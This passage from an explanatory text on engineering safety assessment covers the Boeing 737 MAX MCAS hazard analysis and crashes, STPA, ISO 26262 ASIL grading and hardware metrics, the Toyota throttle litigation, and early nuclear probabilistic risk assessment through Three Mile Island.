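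Boeing had its own contrary evidence. In a simulator session in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing's engineers recorded this in at least six internal documents, which also gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

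The same malfunction was major if the pilots responded in four seconds and catastrophic if they took ten. If Boeing had based the hazard classification on the slower response, the single-sensor design would have been unacceptable regardless of the sensor's failure rate.

The effect on the calculation is easy to see with some invented figures. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in a hundred responds too slowly to survive:

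10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight hour

This is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition. An analyst who assumes that every crew responds in time skips this multiplication and compares only the 10⁻⁵ with the limit for a major condition. More accurate sensor data would not reveal the mistake. The method failed when Boeing chose the severity class and assumed how pilots would respond, before anyone multiplied any probabilities.

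Boeing rated one MCAS failure as "hazardous", which limits its probability to 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the system's failure probability by 10⁻³, the chance that the aircraft would be in a less common part of its flight envelope. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours would then pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a misuse of a figure that the FAA had intended for choosing flight tests.

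Boeing also missed chances to discover that its assumptions about pilots were wrong. In the simulator tests behind the hazard assessment, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a fault that would cause the movement. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but got none of the other warnings that a false sensor reading would trigger. Boeing separately analysed sensor failures, but considered only the worst combination, in which one sensor was dead and the other wrong. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS, and it never examined the case in which only one sensor was wrong.

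### What happened on the flights

The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, on the same Lion Air aircraft. A mechanic had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, and the new one read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew switched off the electric trim with the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings to maintenance staff but not that the crew had used the switches.

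The next crew, on Lion Air flight 610, faced the same fault without that information. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, and the first officer asked air traffic control for both figures. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected the movement, and MCAS activated again, more than 20 times in about six minutes. They did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

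Boeing had concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. But any shortfall adds up, so if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim after five cycles. After a test flight in June 2016, a Boeing engineer had asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but acknowledged that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

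After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure for this fault, but it still relied on the pilots to diagnose the problem and cut off the trim motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently did so in March 2019, after their left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right one's. By then the stabiliser was already far out of position, and they had to keep pulling back on the control column to stay level.

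With the motor off, pilots must turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, and the force required rises with airspeed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force. The flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew turned the motor back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

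Only one of the three crews that faced this fault recovered, and it had a third pilot's help. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the assumption that the crew always succeeds. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' response. An alert meant to show that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed also did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known this since August 2017 but did not acknowledge it until after the Lion Air crash.

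### Whether the design complied with the rules

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and considerable evidence supports them. Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that both organisations had followed the existing rules when deciding which requirements applied to the modified aircraft.

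Compliance is doubtful on other points. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. That charge is fair if an MCAS malfunction should have been classed as catastrophic, but much weaker if "major" was the correct class. The international reviewers thought MCAS and related functions might also count as a stall identification system, in which case their vulnerability to a single failure would not meet accepted FAA guidance. They also found many departures from ARP4754A, the development standard Boeing had chosen to follow. Boeing's own instructions called for removing hazards by design before relying on pilots to handle them.

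The FAA was poorly placed to challenge the assessment. It had at first kept the authority to approve safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that authority to a Boeing unit that acted on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45. Boeing submitted its hazard summary too late for the FAA to influence the design, and the summary left out important assumptions.

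Boeing also had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. In June 2013, its employees planned to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In March 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, who wrote its report, could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. They concluded that the regulatory system was defective if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months.

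### Repairs to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft lists the use of a single sensor and MCAS's repeated commands first among the safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to act only once for each high-angle event. An independent board of safety and flight-test experts evaluated the redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

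Changes to the 737 MAX did not correct the method used to assess its safety. In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and other airliner makers recheck every assessment that assumed an immediate and correct pilot response, this time considering all the alerts that the underlying fault could produce. It also asked the FAA to develop validated tools for testing such assumptions, and to require cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed that the FAA examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

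Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 115 directs the FAA to require a system safety assessment for each significant change to an existing airliner design. The manufacturer must consider how individual errors and failures affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. It must also update the assessment after later significant changes and give the FAA the data and assumptions behind it. Under these rules, an assessment of MCAS would have had to cover the low-speed version and disclose the basis for the assumed four-second pilot response.

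Section 115 also contains an instruction on clear documentation, which the FAA followed in its 2024 circular. Manufacturers who use the circular have to document the crew's response better, but they still don't assign it a probability.

### Leveson's alternative: unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents in software-heavy systems happen while every component does what its designers specified. MCAS is close to such a case. The sensor readings were false, but the software responded to them as specified. Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem, so analysts look for dangerous commands as well as broken parts.

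Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft diving when it should be climbing. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. On the MAX, this diagram would include the pilots as well as MCAS, the stabiliser and the sensors. Next, they check each command against four ways it could be unsafe, which the table applies to MCAS in hindsight.

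| How a command can be unsafe | MCAS's nose-down command |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The aircraft nears a stall and MCAS does nothing |
| Given when it is dangerous | MCAS lowers the nose although the true angle of attack is safe |
| Too early, too late or out of order | MCAS acts again before the pilots have restored trim |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The stabiliser moves so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up |

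In the last step, analysts look for why each unsafe command might occur. A false sensor reading is an obvious cause of the command in the second row. The analysts would then trace everything else that reading affects, including the column shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. They would also analyse the pilots' commands in the same way, asking why a crew might not switch off the trim motor in time. Boeing's simulator tests left out this connection between the cause of the malfunction and the pilots' ability to recognise it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA develop methods that can find such interactions between systems.

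STPA might not have prevented the MAX crashes. A conventional failure modes analysis also covers the effects of a wrong sensor reading, and Boeing employees raised concerns about both the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated activation without using STPA. The company dismissed their concerns, and it could have dismissed the same findings from STPA.

Engineers who use probabilistic methods object mainly that STPA produces no number. It can show that a false reading leads to a dive, but not whether two sensors are enough or the aircraft needs three, and it gives a regulator nothing to compare with 10⁻⁹ per hour. Critics also point out that an analysis can generate hundreds of scenarios without ranking them, and that the results depend on how well the analysts draw the control structure. Leveson replies that probabilities for software errors and human decisions are often guesses, and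 that a precise-looking figure can discourage people from fixing a hazard. Engineers can combine the methods by using STPA to find scenarios and fault trees to quantify those that depend on measurable failure rates. For MCAS, a fault tree would give the sensor's failure probability, but engineers would still need realistic trials with ordinary airline pilots to estimate the chance that a startled crew responds in time.

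## ISO 26262: how carmakers grade electronic hazards

Boeing's choice of severity class relied on an implicit assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Carmakers make similar assumptions about drivers, but their electronics safety standard, ISO 26262, requires engineers to rate them separately. For each hazard, engineers grade how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. Together, the three grades determine how rigorous the development must be.

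ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011. The current edition, published in December 2018, added requirements for trucks, buses and motorcycles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the series as an adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions and excludes a system's "nominal performance". If a camera works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian in fog, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, or ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

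### From a malfunction to an ASIL

Engineers grade hazards early in the project, in a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They first define the "item", such as the braking system, by what it does for the vehicle. They then list the ways each function could go wrong. Brakes could fail to act, act too weakly or too strongly, act on one side only, or act when nobody has asked for braking.

Next, they place each malfunction in driving situations. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) did this in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. They described 201 situations using six variables: speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. They reduced the brake system's possible malfunctions to nine hazards for the whole vehicle, such as unintended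 deceleration.

Engineers then rate each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales. They must ignore any safety mechanisms inside the item, because the rating is used to decide how good those mechanisms must be. The percentages and frequencies below come from examples in the standard's annex.

| Grade | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
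| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year, or under 1% of driving time | At least 90% can avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more, or 1–10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% can avoid it |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive, or over 10% of driving time | – |

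A table in the standard converts each combination into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that the table amounts to simple addition:

- S + E + C = 10: ASIL D
- S + E + C = 9: ASIL C
- S + E + C = 8: ASIL B
- S + E + C = 7: ASIL A
- 6 or less, or any grade of zero: quality management (QM)

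QM means that the company's ordinary engineering practice is enough and that ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements.

Suppose a brake controller applies full braking on a dry motorway at 120 km/h without a command from the driver or any other system. A car or lorry behind could hit the vehicle at high speed and kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving makes up more than a tenth of many drivers' time on the road, so exposure is E4. The driver cannot release the brakes and the person behind has little time to react, so controllability is C3. The sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives ASIL D.

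The same malfunction gets lower grades in other situations. The ratings in this table are illustrative, except class E1 for icy roads, which Becker and colleagues also assign.

| Full braking without a request | S | E | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry motorway, traffic behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | ASIL D |
| City street at 40 km/h, car close behind | 1 | 4 | 3 | ASIL B |
| Icy motorway | 3 | 1 | 3 | ASIL A |
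| Car park at walking pace | 0 | 4 | 1 | QM |

The hazard as a whole gets the highest result, so unrequested full braking is ASIL D. Becker and colleagues reached the same grade for unintended deceleration.

Each hazard then gets a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended deceleration", which carries the hazard's ASIL. Some manufacturers add a threshold to the goal, such as 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers derive more detailed requirements from the goals, and each requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals it serves. In the NHTSA study, eight safety goals led to 198 requirements for the brake system. Requirements often describe a safe state, for instance one in which the brake electronics are shut down and the driver has plain hydraulic brakes.

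A malfunction that could kill can still be rated QM if the situation is very rare and nearly everyone could cope with it (S3, E1, C1). The FAA's severity classes leave much less room for this, because a catastrophic condition stays catastrophic however rarely it would occur. The ASIL also depends on which system is being analysed. Becker and colleagues rated unintended sideways motion only ASIL B as a braking hazard because they assumed the driver could still steer, and noted that the same hazard might get a higher rating in an analysis of the steering.

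### How much the ratings depend on judgement

The grades on each scale are roughly a factor of ten apart. Up to 1% of people fail to avoid the harm at C1 and up to 10% at C2, while the exposure classes divide at 1% and 10% of driving time. Adding the grades is therefore a rough way of multiplying probabilities, but it loses a lot of detail. For example, a hazard graded S3 and C3 is ASIL C if drivers spend 9% of their time in the situation (E3), but ASIL D if they spend 11% (E4).

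In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), Michael Krisper, an engineer at Graz University of Technology, considers such borderline cases the main problem. He estimates that lowering a grade from D to C can halve the development effort. He also finds the exposure classes ambiguous, because analysts can measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and switching between the two can change the grade completely. The border between E2 (a few times a year for "the great majority of drivers") and E3 (once a month for "an average driver") is also unclear.

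Analysts can also lower a grade by describing the situation more narrowly. "Driving on a motorway" may be E4, "driving on a motorway with a lorry close behind" E3, and the same in heavy rain E2. For unrequested braking, these would give ASIL D, C and B. The standard forbids a level of detail that leads to an inappropriately low ASIL, but leaves engineers and reviewers to decide what is inappropriate. Companies have a financial reason to prefer the lower grade, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) repeats a warning that the extra rigour of the higher levels can bias ratings and make them inconsistent.

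The German car industry association publishes a catalogue of exposure ratings for common situations, which removes some of the disagreement. Controllability ratings rely more on the judgement of experienced test drivers, supported by statistics where they exist. The analysts in the NHTSA study agreed on severity and exposure for every case of unintended acceleration, but one analyst rated the controllability of a situation C2 and another rated it C3. They never resolved the difference, and the final table lists the hazard as ASIL C with a footnote noting this.

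Krisper would replace the table with estimated ranges and probability distributions. That would require much the same guesses about drivers and traffic, but readers could see how uncertain those guesses were. But engineers can use the table at the start of a project, when they have little data, and a supplier on another continent will understand what "ASIL D" demands. The table also records the controllability rating separately, so a reviewer can challenge that rating.

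The controllability rating makes less sense if nobody is driving. Schildbach expects it to rise to C3 for automated cars because the person inside may be unable to take over, which would push most of the cars' safety goals towards the higher ASILs. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes recording other evidence beside the C rating, including results from deliberately injected faults and studies of how predictable the vehicle is to observers. The proposal would not allow this evidence to justify a lower ASIL elsewhere in the safety case.

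### Targets for random hardware failures

The ASIL determines three numerical targets for the electronics behind a safety goal. The **single-point fault metric** is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal by themselves, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism catches them. The **latent fault metric** is the share of these faults, again by failure rate, that do not stay hidden. The third target limits the average rate, per hour of operation, at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal.

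| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric | Violations of the safety goal per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

The standard treats the figures for ASIL B, and the latent fault figure for ASIL C, as recommendations. Engineers often quote the hourly rates in "failures in time", or FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The limit for ASIL D is 10 FIT.

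For example, a chip in a brake controller might fail at a rate of 100 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, with every fault able to cause unrequested braking. A monitor catches 99% of these faults and shuts the controller down in time. The rate that remains is:

100 × 10⁻⁹ × (1 − 0.99) = 1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

This is a tenth of the hourly limit for ASIL D, and the single-point fault metric is exactly 99%. If the safety goal depended on twenty such chips, the metric would still be 99%, but the hourly rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, twice the limit. A single unmonitored part that fails at 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would meet the hourly limit with a single-point fault metric of zero. The metric also gives some protection against bad data. If all the real failure rates were ten times higher than the handbook figures, the calculated hourly rate would be ten times too low, but the metric would stay the same.

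The monitor can fail too. Suppose it does so silently, at a rate of 50 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The chip and monitor together then have a failure rate of 150 × 10⁻⁹, of which 149 × 10⁻⁹ remains after removing the uncaught dangerous faults:

latent fault metric = 1 − 50/149 ≈ 66%

This fails the 90% target for ASIL D. If a self-test at every start detects 90% of monitor failures, the rate of hidden failures falls to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and the metric rises to about 97%. The problem would have been hard to see from the hourly rate alone. Even after 10,000 hours without a self-test, the chance that the monitor had failed would be 50 × 10⁻⁹ × 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. Multiplied by the chip's failure rate, that adds only 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

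These calculations treat each part's failure rate as constant throughout its life. *SISSA* (2024), a proposal for monitoring car electronics, compares this assumption with the usual "bathtub curve", in which parts fail more often when they are new and again when they wear out. The constant rate matches only the flat middle of the curve.

The ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour is ten times the FAA's one in a billion, and car fleets are much larger than airliner fleets. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, accumulate 400 million hours. At exactly that limit, they would violate a given safety goal four times a year. Schildbach considers the standard's failure rates too high for the public to accept in automated cars, but adds that systems developed under ISO 26262 generally do far better than their targets.

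Chip makers usually design a chip before they know which car it will go into. They develop it as a "safety element out of context", using assumptions about the system around it, and list those assumptions in a safety manual. The manual might give the chip a failure rate of 3 FIT, leaving 7 FIT of the ASIL D limit for everything else. Such figures depend on how the customer uses the chip. In *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (2026), a report in the Chinese motor-industry newspaper 中国汽车报, safety engineers at the chip maker Novosense describe a manual that assumes a separate watchdog chip, which restarts the processor if it stops responding. If the customer relies on the processor's internal watchdog instead, the calculated metrics no longer hold.

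All three targets cover only random hardware failures. If a programmer gets the braking formula wrong, a processor that meets every ASIL D target will still carry out the wrong formula. A claim that a controller "meets 10⁻⁸ per hour" therefore does not cover its software.

### Graded methods for software

For software, the ASIL determines which development methods the standard recommends. Part 6 contains tables in which "++" means highly recommended, "+" recommended, and "o" no recommendation either way. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces one from the first edition, on how a program should handle errors while it is running:

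| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery, such as going back to an earlier valid state | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation, which keeps the most important functions going | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Other tables cover the design, the programming rules and the tests. For unit tests, the standard highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage only at ASIL D, much as DO-178C reserves it for level A. A company may use a method outside the tables if it explains how that method meets the underlying requirement.

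As in aviation, this work gives no failure rate, and ISO 26262 does not estimate how many fewer dangerous errors an ASIL D program contains than an ASIL B program. The approach also invites box-ticking. In *Developments in ISO 26262* (2024), Ward, who heads functional safety at the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, still saw "tick box" attitudes after nearly twenty years of work on the standard, even though it mostly sets goals and lets companies decide how to meet them.

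The standard does allow one route based on a measured rate. A company can reuse an existing component, including software, if field records show it is "proven in use". For ASIL D, Schildbach puts the limit at one incident in a billion hours. The million cars in the earlier example would need two and a half years to log that many hours, and the record would be relevant only if the new car used the component in the same way.

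### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Developing a complex component to ASIL D can be very expensive. Engineers can avoid it through ASIL decomposition, in which two independent parts each satisfy the same safety requirement and each gets a lower level. With QM counted as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels of the two parts have to add up to the original:

- ASIL D becomes B and B, C and A, or D and QM.
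- ASIL C becomes B and A, or C and QM.
- ASIL B becomes A and A, or B and QM.
- ASIL A becomes A and QM.

To prevent unrequested braking, one program could calculate the brake pressure while another, on a separate chip, cuts power to the pump if nobody has asked for braking. Each program could then be developed to ASIL B. The two chips together would still have to meet the ASIL D hardware targets for single-point faults, latent faults and hourly failure rate.

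*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to decompose a requirement: a complex part may be unable to meet the higher level, meeting it may cost too much, or the part may come from a project that did not follow ISO 26262. The paper treats decomposition as a way to save money, but Krisper argues that it raises costs tremendously because the company has to build a second, independent part that is different enough to avoid common-cause failures. Both can be right, since the saving depends on whether the second part is a small monitor or another complete controller.

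A more serious objection is that ISO 26262 gives no data to show that two ASIL B programs together are as safe as one ASIL D program. Anyone can check with a fault tree that two independent hardware channels are much more reliable than one, but nobody has a comparable calculation for development rigour. If both teams work from the same mistaken requirement, both programs will be wrong at the same moment. Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams wrote versions of the same software and made the same errors.

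Companies must support the claim of independence by analysing dependent failures, checking for shared power supplies, sensors, code and specifications. For hardware, they can roughly quantify what the two parts have in common, as with the 1% in the brake example at the start. For software, reviewers have to judge from the documents. The split into D and QM needs particular care, because the whole safety argument then depends on the ASIL D part. A monitor that can recognise unrequested braking by itself is a good candidate for that part. If it depends on information from the QM part, the two are not independent and the decomposition is invalid.

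### A voluntary standard with legal consequences

ISO 26262 has no legal force of its own, and its effect varies between countries.

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly set performance tests such as stopping distances. NHTSA does not approve the design before sale, and none of the federal standards requires ISO 26262. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, even in a car that passes every federal test.

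Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. The UN regulations on car brakes (No. 13-H) and steering (No. 79) have annexes on complex electronic control systems, which require the manufacturer to describe its safety concept and submit an analysis, such as a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, of how the system behaves when something fails. Testers can then simulate faults to check the analysis. A company that has followed ISO 26262 already has most of this evidence, but the authority assesses the vehicle against the UN regulations.

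China has in effect turned ISO 26262 from a voluntary method into a legal requirement for some systems. Three mandatory national standards, on automatic emergency braking, combined driver assistance and automated driving, refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese version of ISO 26262. The industry ministry announced the one on automated driving in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). 中国汽车报 reports that a review of the functional safety documents is becoming compulsory for market access, alongside track and road tests. Xi Wenxia, a chip safety specialist, told the newspaper that driving tests can hardly reproduce faults inside a chip and so cannot show that the car would stay safe if one occurred.

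Carmakers extend the standard to suppliers everywhere through contracts. A carmaker and its supplier usually sign a development interface agreement that sets out who delivers which evidence and who checks it. In the arrangement Novosense's engineers describe, the chip maker shows that the chip meets its ASIL under the stated assumptions, the system supplier shows that those assumptions hold in the actual system, and the carmaker shows that the vehicle meets its safety goals. Disputes often arise when a customer wants to use an ASIL C chip in an ASIL D controller. That may be acceptable if the customer adds safety mechanisms and provides the evidence for them.

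Courts can also take the standard into account. Under European product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. Schildbach notes that Germany and some other countries allow a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time, and that lawyers largely equate that knowledge with ISO 26262. In the US, a manufacturer's case is much stronger if it can show it followed or exceeded the industry's best practice. Ignoring the standard may matter more, because a company whose competitors follow it would have to explain why it did not. In 2018, Schildbach found almost no court cases involving ISO 26262, so much of this was still expert opinion.

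### Toyota: judging software after the fact

The best-known legal dispute about car software concerned vehicles designed before ISO 26262 existed. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal could stick. Some owners reported sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain, and they suspected the electronic throttle. In this system, a computer opens the engine's air valve in response to signals from the pedal.

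NHTSA commissioned NASA to examine the throttle's circuits and software. In February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The two agencies could identify only the sticking and trapped pedals as causes. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further and said that there "is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*).

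LaHood's statement was stronger than NASA's finding. NASA's engineers wrote that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration. They also found that two particular faults in the pedal's sensor circuits could together produce the same signal as a pressed pedal, although they saw no sign in warranty records that this had happened on the road.

A jury in Oklahoma heard a different assessment in October 2013. Six years earlier, a 2005 Toyota Camry had sped off a motorway exit and crashed, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had studied the source code for many months. He testified that a corrupted memory location could stop a software task that controlled both the throttle and several of the fail-safes, and that the watchdog might not detect the failure.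 He also criticised the tangled code and many departures from common programming rules. Toyota denied that its software was defective and blamed the driver.

The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before it could decide on punitive damages. Nobody had recovered a record of the task's failure from the crashed car, but such a failure could have occurred without leaving a fault code. The jurors had to decide what was more likely than not, which is a lower standard than scientific proof. Their verdict does not prove that a software error caused the crash, but the software could still have been unsafe even though NASA did not find such an error.

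Neither side could settle the matter with a failure rate, because even after millions of Toyotas had driven for years, a very rare software failure would be hard to distinguish in their accident records from drivers pressing the wrong pedal. They therefore argued about how Toyota had designed, checked and documented the program. Under ISO 26262, companies must produce that evidence during development, when they can still correct any problems it reveals. For an ASIL D throttle function, the dependent failure analysis should check whether one software task stopping could disable both the throttle control and its fail-safes.

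In response to the 2011 findings, NHTSA planned rules on brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, and research on the reliability of electronic controls. NHTSA's research programme on car electronics later produced the brake study by Becker and colleagues.

### The third edition

ISO is revising the whole standard. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the Draft International Standard of the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026). Voting on the drafts of Part 8, on supporting processes, and Part 10, which contains guidelines, began the same day.

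In its *Automotive Standards Update*, Omnex, a firm that trains car suppliers, expects the new edition to be published in the second quarter of 2028. It could appear sooner, because Omnex expected the Draft International Standard at the end of 2027 and the vote on it began about a year earlier. However, ISO's timetable has slipped before. In January 2024, Ward expected publication at the end of 2027. National bodies can also still ask for changes that require another draft.

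The revision has to cover cars whose electronics no longer resemble those of 2011. Ward points out that the original standard was designed for separate systems, such as brakes or steering, each with its own controller. Many newer cars run several of these functions on one central computer, which makes it harder to say where an item ends and to show that a fault in one program cannot disturb another. Carmakers also want to use large existing programs such as the Linux operating system, whose developers did not follow ISO 26262. Omnex lists the validation of machine learning, including its training data, among the gaps the committees need to address.

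The draft exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition appears, so cars designed under the 2018 edition will keep entering the market for some years afterward.

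## Probabilistic risk assessment in US nuclear regulation

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear power plant, analysts list the events that could start an accident, draw an event tree for each, use fault trees to estimate how often the safeguards fail, and sum the results for the whole plant. The best-known total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of times a reactor core suffers damage per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). By contrast, engineers who follow the FAA's circular or ISO 26262 set a limit for each hazard separately, and neither document requires them to add the hazards together.

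The NRC withdrew its support for the headline result of the first probabilistic risk assessment, but came to value the method after an accident. In March 2026, it completed a licensing rule based on it.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The engineers who designed America's first large reactors worked from a fixed list of accidents, such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, and generally did not calculate how likely each one was. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, asked the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the risk. His team of about 60 people modelled two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had since taken over regulation, published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975.

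Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about once in 3,000. For 100 reactors, the central estimate means one melted core every 200 years. The team also found that large pipe breaks contributed little to the total. Small leaks, losses of electrical power and human mistakes contributed more, although designers had paid them less attention.

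The more provocative public summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as for a meteorite strike. Kaplan and Garrick later proposed their "other" category in reply to critics of this study.

The NRC appointed a review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978. It praised the use of event trees and fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. But it could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that their error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, weak statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures, among other things.

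One of the disputed techniques is easy to try on the earlier example of two brake controllers, where the rate of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰ if they are independent and 10⁻⁵ if they always fail together. In some calculations, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of two such extremes:

√(10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

This gives the same answer whether the channels share a flooded compartment or are in separate buildings. If the channels shared 1% of their failures, the true figure would be about 10⁻⁷, three times higher.

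In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown why such connections matter. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cable insulation, and the damage disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

### Three Mile Island

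Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

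The Three Mile Island accident combined a small leak with human error, and Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to both. Traditional design analysis had concentrated on large breaks and single equipment failures. Investigators for the President and for the NRC criticised this emphasis, and the NRC's investigators also recommended wider use of probabilistic methods.

American power reactors had accumulated fewer than 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident. If one melt occurred every 20,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, the chance of seeing one that soon was at most about 1 in 40. At the study's upper bound for the melt rate, the chance was about 1 in 6. The accident therefore didn't prove the estimate wrong, but it gave no reason to trust it either.

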